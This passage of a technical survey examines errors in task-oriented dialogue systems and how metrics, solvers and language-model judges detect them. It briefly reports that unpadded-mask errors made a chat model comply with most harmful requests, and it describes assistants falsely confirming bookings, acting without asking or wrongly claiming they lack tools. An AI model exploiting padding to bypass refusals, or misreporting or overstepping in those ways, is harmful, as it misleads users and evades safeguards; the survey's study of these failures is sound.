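| "on PAD at 1pm" | Tuesday | KB |
| "gonna be PAD in" | warm | KB |
| "I have a PAD away away" | a place or type of place | KB |
| "PAD nearest gas station" | the | driver's request |
| "setting PAD reminder" | a | driver's request |
| "your PAD meeting PAD the in" | next; is | driver's request |
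| "PAD is the is PAD the to" | unclear | unclear |

PAD replaces a KB value three times and an ordinary word five times. The network could have copied seven of the eight replaced words from its input.

The paper's only comment is that Ptr-Unk often fails to copy the correct token, with the tea-shop reply as the example. This explanation fits the other seven words better than it fits the example. The word missing from the tea-shop reply is "there", which appears in neither the table nor the conversation, so the network should have taken it from its list of common words.

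Ptr-Unk got more entities right than the attention model but scored lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human replies (8.3 against 9.3). A padding symbol in mid-sentence would contribute to the lower score, as would the repeated words. Madotto and colleagues did not measure how much the padding lowered Ptr-Unk's scores.

### Looking for the cause

The README that Madotto and colleagues published with their code describes Ptr-Unk as a combination of attention and a pointer network. Its sample command trains the model on the In-Car data in batches of two, and a later version uses batches of eight. Conversations of different lengths in one batch need padding, so the training input must have included padding symbols. The README does not mention masks, so readers can only infer from the replies which mask, if any, was missing.

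An unmasked training loss is an unlikely cause. It would train the network to output PAD repeatedly after the end symbol, but in the printed replies an ordinary word follows every PAD. Plain Seq2Seq and the attention model also choose words from a vocabulary, and according to the README, the models' files share a structure and much of their code. If the loss were the cause, those two models would probably have produced PAD as well.

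A pointer without a mask explains the padding better. Nearly all the missing words were available to copy, and plain Seq2Seq and the attention model have no pointer. Mem2Seq has one, but its training gives the pointer a correct target at every step, which may have kept it from copying padding.

Even so, a missing mask can't be the whole cause. Ptr-Unk got every reply right on three of the five bAbI tasks. The test sets for those tasks have about 19,000 system replies, and a single PAD would have made a reply wrong. If the program lacked the same mask there, the network had learned to score real words above padding, which it failed to do on the harder In-Car data.

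Running the trained network on one conversation at a time would test this account. A batch of one needs no padding, so every PAD should disappear without further training if the pointer is the source, but PAD should remain if it comes from the vocabulary.

### What the mask would leave unsolved

Without a mask over the padding, the system's reply to a driver can depend on which other conversations are in the same batch. A longer conversation in the batch adds padding positions to the driver's, and these reduce the attention weight on the driver's words. This is a programming error that a few lines of code can fix.

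The mask doesn't help the pointer find the right word, though. In "Your tennis match is on PAD at 1pm", the time is also wrong, since the match is at 11am and the 1pm event is a meeting with HR. With a mask, the pointer would have had to select something else, most likely a day. Three of the calendar's six events are on Tuesday, the day of the match, so a blind choice among the days would give the driver the wrong day half the time.

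In Ptr-Unk, the pointer probably put its weight on padding when no position was a good match. Mem2Seq includes a sentinel for this case, but the model can then produce a false word from the vocabulary. A "not found" option would help the driver by making the system ask a question or say that it has no answer.

Restricting what the pointer copies can also help. Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained their network to copy only KB entities already mentioned in the conversation and to take all other words from the vocabulary. A pointer trained this way should be inactive where the reply needs "the" or "a", two of the words that Ptr-Unk replaced with PAD.

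### An end symbol used as padding

Many language models have no separate padding symbol, so developers reuse the symbol that marks the end of a text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) lists this reuse among the recurring mistakes that can corrupt a model's output without warning.

The trouble comes from how programs usually build the loss mask. PyTorch 0.2.0 added an option to ignore every target with a given number, and a user in *How can i compute seq2seq loss using mask?* recommends it because their padding symbol is number 0. In the German example, this option removes the four padding symbols and keeps the end symbol. But if the end symbol is also the padding symbol, the option removes all five, and the network trains on the three words but never on when to stop.

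An assistant with this fault might give the right address for Palo Alto Cafe and then continue with a second offer, or with the driver's next line, until it reaches a length limit. A model that learned in earlier training to stop may still stop, so the mistake is easy to miss. Building the mask from the length of each reply avoids the problem because the program then keeps the first end symbol and ignores the four after it.

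### Unmasked padding in chat models

Padding can also affect a reply without appearing in it. If a developer leaves out the attention mask when using the Hugging Face transformers library, the model treats padding as part of the prompt. Himelstein and colleagues reproduced this error in ten open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by putting up to 128 padding symbols in front of each prompt and marking them as real input.

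With four or more padding symbols, the quality of answers to 128 questions dropped sharply for both Llama 2 models and the smallest of the older Qwen models. When asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with up to four padding symbols, gave an empty reply with eight, and produced strings of zeros and unrelated German and English words with 16 or more. Quality fell less for newer Llama models. It did not fall for the Gemma models, and sometimes improved.

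Llama 3.1 8B stayed fluent, but its answers changed with the amount of padding. One test question was whether a grandfather or his grandson had been uncomfortable using a phone, and the text did not contain the answer. With different amounts of padding, the model's answer was the grandfather, the grandson or "can't be determined". The model refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding symbols, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. A short question could easily get that much padding if it shared a batch with a long prompt.

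These models were always trained with padding masked, so they never learned to ignore it. By contrast, *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that other filler, in the form of long runs of repeated punctuation or separators in a prompt, consistently improved reasoning. Punctuation, unlike padding, appears throughout a model's training data, which may explain part of the difference.

A network can also learn to reduce the effect of padding. The model in *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026) compresses two tokens into one vector and replaces any missing token with padding. In a sample run, the vector for two padding symbols had a length of 0.39, about a tenth of that for any other kind of pair. When only the second token was padding, the compressed vector was closer to the first token's own vector than when both tokens were real (a cosine similarity of 0.70 against 0.49).

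### Turn markers and unfilled placeholders

Chat models use other control symbols to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The program running the model is supposed to stop generation at the end marker and remove it before displaying the reply. If the program expects a different model's markers, it may print the marker as text or let the model go on to write the user's next turn.

Placeholders can leak into replies in much the same way as padding symbols. Madotto and colleagues give "You have a football game at football_time with football_party" as an example of what the Key-Value Retrieval Network learned to generate, and the GLMP sketches of Wu and colleagues contain similar placeholders. If the step that fills them returns nothing and the program doesn't check, the user sees the placeholder.

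A program can find all these symbols by searching the reply for a short list of strings, but it can't find a wrong address this way. It can also prevent the decoder from producing PAD. Deleting the symbol is a poor repair because "Your tennis match is on at 1pm" still has no day, and the time is still wrong.

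## How the errors are measured, and what the measures miss

To find a wrong address in a system's reply, a program needs a reference to compare it with. Most published scores for dialogue systems use the human reply from the same point in the conversation, because every test dialogue already contains one.

### Overlap with a human reply

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a system's replies share with the human ones. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the system's replies that also occur in the human references, $c$ the total length of the replies and $r$ that of the references. Then

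$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

usually multiplied by 100. The first factor penalizes replies that are too short. A sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a word earns nothing.

Entity F1 ignores the wording and compares only the entities. With $TP$ for entities in both replies, $FP$ for those only in the system's and $FN$ for those only in the human's,

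$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Researchers add up the counts for both scores over the whole test set, but a single reply is enough to show how they behave. Suppose the human wrote "Palo Alto Cafe is located at 436 Alger Dr":

| System's reply | BLEU | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Cafe is located at 329 El Camino Real | 51.7 | 50 |
| You will find Palo Alto Cafe at 436 Alger Dr | 38.0 | 100 |
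| Palo Alto Cafe is 4 miles away at 436 Alger Dr | 46.9 | 80 |

The first reply would wrongly send the driver to The Westin, yet it has the highest BLEU score. It shares 6 of its 10 words with the reference, 5 of its 9 two-word sequences, 4 of its 8 three-word sequences and 3 of its 7 four-word sequences. The problem gets worse when each name or address is joined into a single token, as in the In-Car data. The first reply then scores 66.9, and the second scores zero because it shares no three-token sequence with the reference.

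Entity F1 correctly ranks the false reply last, but the third reply loses 20 points for a correct distance that the human didn't mention. Entity F1 also can't show where a wrong address came from, and an invented address could score better than The Westin's. If the scoring program finds entities by matching them against a fixed list, it won't recognize an address that isn't on the list. The false reply would then have one correct entity, one missing and none wrong, for a score of 67.

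### How well people match people

Eric and colleagues estimated how high these scores could go by hiring a second group of workers to write the car assistant's replies for the In-Car test dialogues. The table repeats the systems' correctness ratings, out of 5, for comparison.

| Replies from | BLEU | Entity F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based pipeline | 6.6 | 43.8 | 3.96 |
| Network copying only from the conversation | 11.0 | 37.0 | 3.52 |
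| Key-Value Retrieval Network | 13.2 | 48.0 | 3.70 |
| Second group of people | 13.5 | 60.7 | not rated |

The Key-Value Retrieval Network's BLEU score was almost as high as a person's, but in live conversations workers rated human partners 4.04 for humanlikeness and the network 3.09. The pipeline gave the most correct replies of the three systems, yet its BLEU score was far below those of both networks. It wrote from a small set of templates, which seldom matched the wording of the human replies.

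Entity F1 penalizes accurate answers that give different details from the reference, so the human score of 60.7 doesn't mean that people got four entities in ten wrong. Suppose two people each answer a question about a café by giving its name and two of its four other details, chosen at random. Both answers are accurate, but they share the name and only one detail on average, so the average score of one against the other is 66.7.

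A network can exceed the human scores, although Eric and colleagues describe them as an upper bound for models. A person writing a reply doesn't know how the original writer phrased it, while a network trained on thousands of such replies can learn the most common phrasing. CDNet, the row-filtering network of Raghu and colleagues, later reached a BLEU score of 17.8 on the same data. The comparison is rough, because Eric and colleagues scored text with placeholders in place of the entities.

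Madotto and colleagues accept that a correct human reply can have a low BLEU score. They still consider BLEU relevant to task-oriented dialogue, where replies follow recurring patterns and have to contain particular entities, but they suggest that entity F1 may be more comprehensive. The café example supports their preference, because most of the sentence still matches when only the address is wrong. The more regular the replies are, the more a false one resembles a true one.

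### Why two papers score the same baseline differently

Eric and colleagues reported an entity F1 of 30.0 for Seq2Seq with attention on the In-Car data, while Madotto and colleagues reported 19.9 for the same kind of model. Each group trained its own version, which may explain part of the gap, but they also scored different things.

Eric and colleagues compare placeholders, such as "Pizza My Heart address", so a reply with the right placeholder matches the reference even if the driver would hear the wrong value. Madotto and colleagues compare the actual values. The scores differed most for weather, where the baseline scored 42.4 with placeholders and 25.6 with actual values.

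Madotto and colleagues object that such a network only learns a "canonicalized language model". This is a valid criticism of the score whenever events repeat. In the calendar with three optometrist appointments, the score counts *optometrist_time* as fully correct even if the driver asked about the 4pm appointment and the final lookup returns 10am.

The objection is weaker in navigation, where a stand-in includes the name of the place, so the network has to pick the right restaurant to write "Pizza My Heart address". The network also learns something about accessing the KB, because its entity F1 fell sharply without the KB scores. It learns which entries to look for, but it never has to distinguish between two entries with the same key.

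One clear advantage of stand-ins is that "436 Alger Dr" and "436 Alger Drive" become the same stand-in, whereas a strict text comparison would count the second as an error.

### Counting repeated entities

In its usual form, entity F1 treats the entities in each reply as a set, so a repeated entity counts once. Raghu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the driver who has two appointments at 11am. The human reply includes "one on the 8th at 11am and one on wednesday at 11am". They compare it with two faulty replies and propose a multiset version that counts every occurrence:

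| Reply | Entity F1 | Multiset entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "your appointment is on 8th at 11am" | 80 | 67 |
| "your appointment is on 8th on 8th on 8th and on 8th" | 50 | 25 |

A reply that mentions the same correct entity four times has perfect precision if entities are compared as sets, but three of the four mentions count as wrong if they are compared as multisets.

The change reorders published systems on the In-Car data:

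| System | Entity F1 | Multiset entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CDNet | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| DFNet | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| FG2Seq | 61.1 | 59.1 |
| GLMP | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| EER | 59.0 | 55.1 |

DFNet drops from second place to fourth, and GLMP rises from fourth to second. GLMP's score doesn't fall, probably in part because GLMP can't copy twice from the same memory position. A score can also drop when a system leaves out a repetition that the human reply contains, so wrongly repeated words don't account for all six points DFNet lost.

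The multiset version still misses most of the loops in the printed In-Car replies, because loops like "is is is" and "from from" contain no entities. It also penalizes a good summary. If the reference gives "Wednesday at 2pm" separately for yoga and for the doctor, the reply "both are on Wednesday at 2pm" loses points for mentioning the day and time only once.

### Inform and Success

Results on MultiWOZ usually include two more scores, which compare a conversation with the user's goal instead of with a human reply. A dialogue counts towards the Inform rate if the last venue or train the system offered in each domain meets the user's requirements. It counts towards the Success rate if the system also supplied all the information the user asked for, such as a phone number.

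The scoring program works on delexicalised replies. Suppose the user wants the address of a cheap Thai restaurant in the centre, and the system writes "[restaurant_name] is at [address]". The program counts the name placeholder as an offer, queries the database with the system's belief state, and records the results as the venues offered. At the end of the dialogue, it compares these venues with the user's goal and checks that the [address] placeholder appeared. It doesn't check actual names or addresses, so both scores would be the same if the finished reply gave the address of a different restaurant.

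Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, point out that delexicalisation keeps errors in venue names from affecting the evaluation. They examined 13 systems and had the source code for 12, and only four of those included a program for filling in the placeholders. The published code for the other eight couldn't produce the sentence a user would read.

Inform can detect a misread request because a wrong belief state returns the wrong venues, but the result depends on how the program compares those venues with the ones that fit the user's goal. Suppose the user wants a cheap Thai restaurant in the centre, but the belief state is missing "centre". The query returns four cheap Thai restaurants, only one of which is in the centre. Some programs pick one result at random, so this dialogue passes a quarter of the time. Others always pass it because they need only one result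 to fit the goal. Nekvinda and Dušek require every result to fit, so the dialogue fails.

They scored all 13 systems again with a single program. Some of the results were:

| System | Inform, reported | Inform, re-scored | Success, reported | Success, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
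| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LAVA | 97.5 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Human replies | – | 93.7 | – | 90.9 |

AuGPT and SOLOIST had the same reported Success rate, but their rates turned out to be 12 points apart. UBAR's original evaluation used some of the correct annotations, and AuGPT's collected the offered venues only at the end of each dialogue. DAMD's Inform rate returned to 73.7 under a more lenient evaluation program. Nekvinda and Dušek take this as a sign that the lenient program hides errors in DAMD's belief states.

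LAVA scored higher than the human replies on both measures. It receives the correct belief state as input, so it can't misread the user, and the rest of the test rewards placeholders that appear at the right moment. Its replies to the whole test set contained 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the human replies.

BLEU scores on MultiWOZ have a similar problem, because they depend on how the references are delexicalised. The 13 systems used five styles of delexicalisation, and only 17.5% of the replies with placeholders were identical in all five. For instance, one style leaves "cafe jello gallery" in the middle of an address where another has a placeholder. Changing the style of the references moved a system's BLEU score by up to two points. AuGPT beats DoTS, another of the 13, by 17.0 to 16.6 with references in AuGPT's style, but loses by 15.5 to 15.7 with references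 in a third system's style.

### Checking a dialogue with a constraint solver

*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) checks dialogues against the database, without a human reply for comparison. It treats each dialogue as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program has to give every variable a value without breaking any rule, as in Sudoku.

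In their example, the KB has three restaurants in the centre: Taberna (Spanish, cheap), Espana (Spanish, moderate) and Beirut (Lebanese, cheap). The user asks for Spanish food, and the system says there are three Spanish restaurants. The user then asks for a cheap one, and the system recommends Beirut, which it correctly describes as cheap and Lebanese.

The variables are all the places in the dialogue that mention a value from the KB or a number of results, so "Spanish", "three", "cheap" and "Lebanese" are all variables. Six general rules limit what they can be:

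| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | a value belongs to the same slot as the original one | "in the north", not "in the Indian" |
| C2 | mentions of the same value stay the same throughout | a request for Spanish food gets a reply about Spanish food |
| C3 | values of one slot in a single utterance differ | "Thai or Indian", not "Thai or Thai" |
| C4 | if the dialogue says there are no matches, the KB has none | "There are no Thai restaurants" |
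| C5 | if the dialogue says there are matches, the KB has at least one | "We have many cheap restaurants" |
| C6 | a stated number of matches is exact | "There are two Spanish restaurants" |

A solver called Chuffed then finds every combination of values that obeys the rules. If the dialogue's values are among them, the dialogue is consistent. If not, the program finds the closest combination and reports the differences. Here it would change "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna". Unlike the scores above, these differences show a developer which words are wrong.

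To test the method, Labruna and colleagues paired 108 MultiWOZ dialogues with knowledge bases and randomly changed values in half of them. With variables from MultiWOZ's human annotations, the method classified 91.6% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when it checked each turn separately, because some errors depend on earlier turns, such as suggesting a Lebanese restaurant after the user has asked for Spanish food. With variables identified by GPT-4o, accuracy was 75.9%.

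These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. About 10% of the original dialogues contained annotation errors, which the researchers found and removed using the solver and manual inspection, so the dialogues in the consistent half had already passed a similar check. Half of the test set is also faulty, and few real collections would have so many faulty dialogues. If 100 of 1,000 dialogues were faulty and the automatic version was right about 75.9% of both kinds, it would flag 76 faulty dialogues and 217 sound ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

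The automatic version also checks only part of the dialogue. Its final prompt limits GPT-4o to areas, foods and prices. Names, addresses and phone numbers don't become variables, so the program can't detect errors in them. It could therefore miss a nonexistent restaurant, which Labruna and colleagues give as their main example of a harmful hallucination.

### Why only 14% of dialogues were consistent

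Labruna and colleagues also used the solver to test language models. They replaced the values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues with [MASK] and asked each model to fill the gaps using a knowledge base in its prompt.

| Method | Dialogues fully consistent | Values correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent value for the slot | 6% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 41% |
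| o1 | 14% | 42% |

The 14% of dialogues that were consistent reflects a strict measure, since a restaurant dialogue has 9.8 gaps on average and a single wrong one makes it inconsistent. If every gap were equally difficult and independent of the others, a model that filled 82% of them correctly would complete only 14% of the dialogues. The models filled only about 41% correctly. At that rate, independent errors would leave almost no dialogue consistent, so the errors must be concentrated in certain dialogues.

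Some of those dialogues may have had no valid solution. A breakdown by the number of valid solutions covers only 744 of the 950 dialogues. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024), includes a row for dialogues with no solution, which made up 56 of 131. GPT-3.5 scored zero on all of them. If the 206 missing dialogues also had no solution and were counted as failures, GPT-4o completed about 18% of the solvable dialogues and filled about 59% of their gaps correctly.

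The instructions could also make a correct answer impossible. In an example printed with the earlier prompt, the KB has one British and one European restaurant, and the system's line is "There are no [MASK] restaurants in the area". The only consistent answer is a cuisine that isn't in the KB, such as Thai, but the prompt required the model to fill the gaps from the KB. The printed response fills the gap with "european", which breaks rule C4.

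Labruna and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble keeping to the database, but more than three quarters of the dialogues broke a rule that doesn't involve it. Dropping the exact-count rule, C6, which caused more failures than any other rule, raised the share of consistent dialogues to 21%. Dropping all three database rules raised it only to 23%.

Rule C1 can be unfair in this test, because a mask doesn't show which slot it replaced. "A [MASK] restaurant" could be cheap or British, but only a value from the original slot counts as correct. The masks also cover what the user said, so the model has to predict the request as well as the answer, which a working assistant never has to do. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant gives a false address. The two best models in the test date from 2024.

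### Training a network to spot contradictions

A detector can also learn from examples. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, built a dataset of 3,190 conversations from the In-Car data to train one. They made some final replies contradict the knowledge base by swapping one value for another, and hired people to write replies that contradicted the user's request or the earlier conversation.

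One example has all three faults. The driver wants directions to Valero, a gas station, and the assistant offers a route to Willows Market with heavy traffic. The reply contradicts the request and the earlier conversation, which were both about Valero, and the KB, which lists no traffic for Willows Market.

Keeping the three labels separate helps catch replies that are true but irrelevant. In a conversation about Whole Foods, DFNet replied "mandarin roots is located at 271 springer street". A check against the KB alone could accept this, because the KB for the tea-shop conversation lists Mandarin Roots at that address.

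The best detector, a pre-trained network called BART, got all three labels right in 51.3% of cases, compared with 93.2% for human experts. A detector that called every conversation consistent would score about 35%, since 35.2% of them are. BART was better at recognizing contradictions of the KB (F1 of 76.1) than contradictions of earlier conversation (51.0). It had particular trouble with long KBs and with requests such as "can i have the address", where it had to infer which place the driver meant.

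Qin and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the detector to score dialogue systems, because its results correlated at 0.9 with human judgements. That figure comes from only four systems, and with so few, two unrelated scores would reach a correlation this high about one time in twenty.

### Language models as judges

Many recent evaluations ask a language model to do the checking. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) divides a reply into individual claims and decides whether the context supports each one. The score is the share of claims with support:

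$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}.$$

All three claims in the attention model's second tea-shop reply are false, so a perfect judge would give it zero. Mem2Seq's reply that Palo Alto Cafe and Coupa are both 6 miles away would get one half, because only Coupa is that far. This is a clear improvement on BLEU because neither score depends on how a person worded the reference answer.

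This judge also uses general knowledge, which is a disadvantage when the KB contains unusual facts. The In-Car forecast of snow with a low of 90°F is an extreme case, but a restaurant's new opening hours could cause the same problem. Judges can also favour longer answers or claims in certain positions. *HalluScan* uses a detailed rubric and shuffles the claims to reduce these biases.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that one such judge was right about 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones, in a check of 500 facts from answers that weren't part of dialogues. A judge that was right about 94% of claims, with independent errors, would assess every claim correctly in about 83% of replies containing three claims.

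For systems that act as well as reply, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses the model o4-mini to judge whether an agent's actions, such as clicking a button, are faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The incomplete category is useful in dialogue too. Plain Seq2Seq's reply "The is at at" leaves out the address, which is a different error from giving The Westin's address, but entity F1 would penalize both replies for lacking the correct one.

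Identifying the kind of error is harder than checking a claim. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) gave GPT-4o definitions of all the error types in a dataset, with examples for only some of them, and asked which error the last reply contained. On FEDI-Error, a set of artificial dialogues that are partly task-oriented, GPT-4o named the right type 15% to 19% of the time for types with examples and 11% to 17% for types without. Guessing scored 10% to 13%. Some error types are hard to tell apart, such as ignoring a user's request and ignoring a user's expectation. Every dialogue in the test ended with an error, so the results don't show how well GPT-4o can tell a faulty reply from a correct one.

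Petrak and colleagues built an alternative, SEEED, for errors that nobody has defined yet. A language model summarizes each dialogue, focusing on what went wrong. Two smaller networks turn the dialogue and the summary into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar cases. If a group doesn't match a known error, the language model writes a definition for it. One definition describes a system that fails to extract the information it needs from the user's utterance, which is almost the same as the already defined attribute error.

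When a quarter of the error types were new to it, SEEED correctly assigned 34% of the replies with new errors, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on new errors was 22% when half the types were new and 26% when three quarters were. SEEED also requires the total number of error types in advance, which a developer looking for unknown errors would have to estimate.

### Which measure detects which error

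The table covers the case where the detector or judge receives both the KB and the conversation. A "yes" means the measure can register the error but may not always do so.

| Measure | Invented entity | Wrong-row value | Misread request | Repetition loop | Padding leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | small loss | small loss | small loss | some loss | some loss |
| Entity F1, actual values | yes, if the program recognizes the entity | yes | yes | no | only where it replaces an entity |
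| Entity F1, stand-ins | only if the stand-in is wrong | only if the two rows have different stand-ins | only if the stand-in is wrong | no | only where it replaces an entity |
| Multiset entity F1 | yes, if the program recognizes the entity | yes | yes | repeated entities only | only where it replaces an entity |
| Inform and Success | no | no | yes, if it changes the search results | no | only where it replaces a required placeholder |
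| Constraint solver, automatic version | areas, foods and prices only | areas, foods and prices only | areas, foods and prices only | repeated values only | no |
| Trained contradiction detector | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Language-model judge of claims | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Search for repeated words and symbols | no | no | no | yes | yes |

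## Explicit queries, placeholders and tool calls, and the errors that remain

Scores and judges detect a wrong address only after the system has written it. The older pipelines seldom wrote one, because a program looked up the address and put it into the sentence. Developers have since tried several methods of giving neural networks similar help. Each prevents some of the five errors but not others, and some methods also create new errors.

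### Looking the answer up

For the user who wanted cheap Thai food in the centre, a network can write the belief state and a program can turn it into a database query:

```
SELECT name, address FROM restaurants
WHERE price = 'cheap' AND food = 'thai' AND area = 'centre'
```

Every row the query returns is a real database entry that meets all three conditions, regardless of which restaurants were in the network's training data. But the program runs any conditions it receives. If the user asks for Thai food and the network writes "turkish", the query returns real Turkish restaurants, so explicit queries don't reduce the harm from a misread request.

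A query can also miss a row that exists. This one compares text exactly, so "center" matches nothing in a database that has "centre", and the system tells the user there is no such restaurant. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) saw lookups fail for this reason in a machine-translated Japanese test of customer-service agents. The database still had the customers' names in English, but the simulated customers gave them in Japanese script.

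An explicit query requires a fixed list of slots that someone has to define, and a network trained to fill them usually needs dialogues with labelled belief states. If a user's request fits none of the slots, the system can't look it up in the database.

### Leaving blanks for the facts

In a delexicalised reply, such as "[restaurant_name] is at [address]", the network never writes the address, so it can't invent one. If the program fills every placeholder from the same database row, the name and address also match.

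The program still has to pick the row. If the system has offered two restaurants and the user asks for the address of the second, a program that always uses the first row will give the wrong address, even if the network wrote the right sentence.

Placeholders also prevent the network from using the facts. It can't add that a restaurant is "only" a mile away, or call it the cheaper of two, if it writes the sentence before the program inserts the distance or price. The network can also still repeat itself or make a false claim in the words between the placeholders.

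### Limiting the next word

Another method, like ECO's trie, lets the network write the values itself but limits its choice. When the next word should be a distance, only words in an allowed set $A$ keep any probability:

$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in A} P(v)} \quad \text{for } w \in A.$$

The choice of $A$ determines which errors the method prevents. Take the tea-shop table again, with invented probabilities for the distance to Palo Alto Cafe:

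| Next word | No restriction | Any distance in the KB | Only the café's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 miles | 25% | 46% | 0% |
| 4 miles | 20% | 37% | 100% |
| 1 mile | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 miles | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| 6 miles | 4% | 7% | 0% |

Without a restriction, greedy decoding writes "3 miles", an invented entity. Restricting the output to distances in the KB changes this to "5 miles", a value from the wrong row, which is harder to detect. Restricting it to the café's row gives the right answer regardless of what the network computed, but if the system had selected The Westin's row, the same restriction would force it to write "5 miles".

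The program also has to detect when a distance comes next and handle questions the table can't answer. If a driver asks whether the café allows dogs and the table doesn't include this, allowing only "yes" and "no" forces a guess. The allowed answers need a third option, such as "I don't have that information".

### One booking with a tool-using model

Most current assistants let a language model decide when to look something up. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark covering 25 domains, the assistant first issues tool calls (requests for a program to search or change a database), then writes its reply from the results and the conversation. The model can search again if the first attempt finds nothing, and it can compare or explain the rows it retrieves. But it can still write an address that differs from the one in the tool's output.

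Suppose a user asks for a table for two at a cheap Thai restaurant in the centre on Thursday at 7pm, and wants to bring a dog. The assistant must confirm the details before booking.

| Step | Correct result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to search | calls the restaurant search | answers from memory |
| 2. Fill in the search | Thai, cheap, centre | wrong or missing value |
| 3. Run the search | two matching rows | nothing found because of a spelling difference |
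| 4. Offer a choice | names both restaurants | mixes up their details or chooses for the user |
| 5. Confirm | repeats the day, time and party size | books without asking |
| 6. Book | one booking with the chosen restaurant's ID | wrong restaurant or date, or two bookings |
| 7. Read the response | "fully booked at 7pm" | tells the user the table is booked |
| 8. Answer about the dog | says the database has no such information | says dogs are welcome |

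A program carries out step 3 and the database change in step 6, and the language model does everything else. A false confirmation at step 7 may be the most harmful error, because the user will travel to a restaurant that has no table for them.

Dialogue systems can repeat tool calls as well as words. The failure types in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) include calling the same unsuitable tool repeatedly to try to get a different result, leaving out a necessary call, and making calls in the wrong order. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) distinguishes two opposite mistakes. An assistant may claim that it can't handle a request it has the tools for, or proceed as though it could handle one it has no tools for. The answer about the dog is an example of the second mistake, while a model that declined to search for Thai restaurants would be making the first.

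### Checking before sending

A program can compare the reply with the tool's output before the user sees it. Blocking any name or number that isn't in the output stops invented entities, but it also blocks some correct replies. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and replied $708, a number that appears in neither reservation. The benchmark's own check marked this reply wrong because it searched for "1628", a total that mistakenly included the cancelled reservations.

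A trained detector doesn't need exact matches. Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, fine-tuned a small network to judge whether a belief state, action or reply fits its input. They had few real errors to train on, so they borrowed outputs from other dialogues. For each candidate they computed

$$S_h = S_r - S_s,$$

where $S_r$ measures how closely the candidate relates to the input and $S_s$ how similar it is to the correct output. The candidate with the highest score sounds relevant but differs from the right answer. The detector was more accurate overall than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Command R, but the test errors came from the same procedure, which may have favoured a network trained on such errors.

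Checks can also run before a tool changes anything. *Policy as Code* (2026) puts an in-car assistant's rules into the tools, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a similar system for the same benchmark, CAR-bench. The benchmark's designers could check only 12 of its 19 rules with code, such as the one against using high beams and fog lights together, and needed a language model to judge the other seven.

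| Method | Invented entity | Wrong-row value | Misread request | Repetition loop | Padding leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | impossible in the results, possible in the reply | possible if several rows come back | changes the search | no effect | no effect |
| Placeholders | impossible inside a placeholder | moves to the program that picks the row | reappears in the confirmation | possible between placeholders | an unfilled placeholder can leak instead |
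| Restricted decoding | impossible where the restriction applies | impossible if only the right row is allowed | no effect | possible elsewhere in the reply | impossible where the restriction applies |
| Tool call | possible, though the facts are in the prompt | possible in the call and the reply | moves to the call's arguments | can affect calls as well as words | no effect |
| Check before sending | caught if the check covers that kind of fact | caught if the check compares whole rows | caught only if the check reads the request | easy to catch | easy to catch |

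Every check delays the reply, and a system that blocks a reply needs something else to send.

### Language models in the older pipeline

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested whether language models could run a query-and-placeholder system without special training. At every turn, one prompt asked the model which domain the user was talking about, a second asked for the slot values that had changed, and a third supplied the database results and asked for a delexicalised reply. The researchers tried five models, with and without a few example dialogues. These are some of the MultiWOZ results with examples:

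| Model | Belief state entirely right | Success with its own belief state | Success with the correct belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27% | 44% | 68% |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 16% | 19% | 46% |
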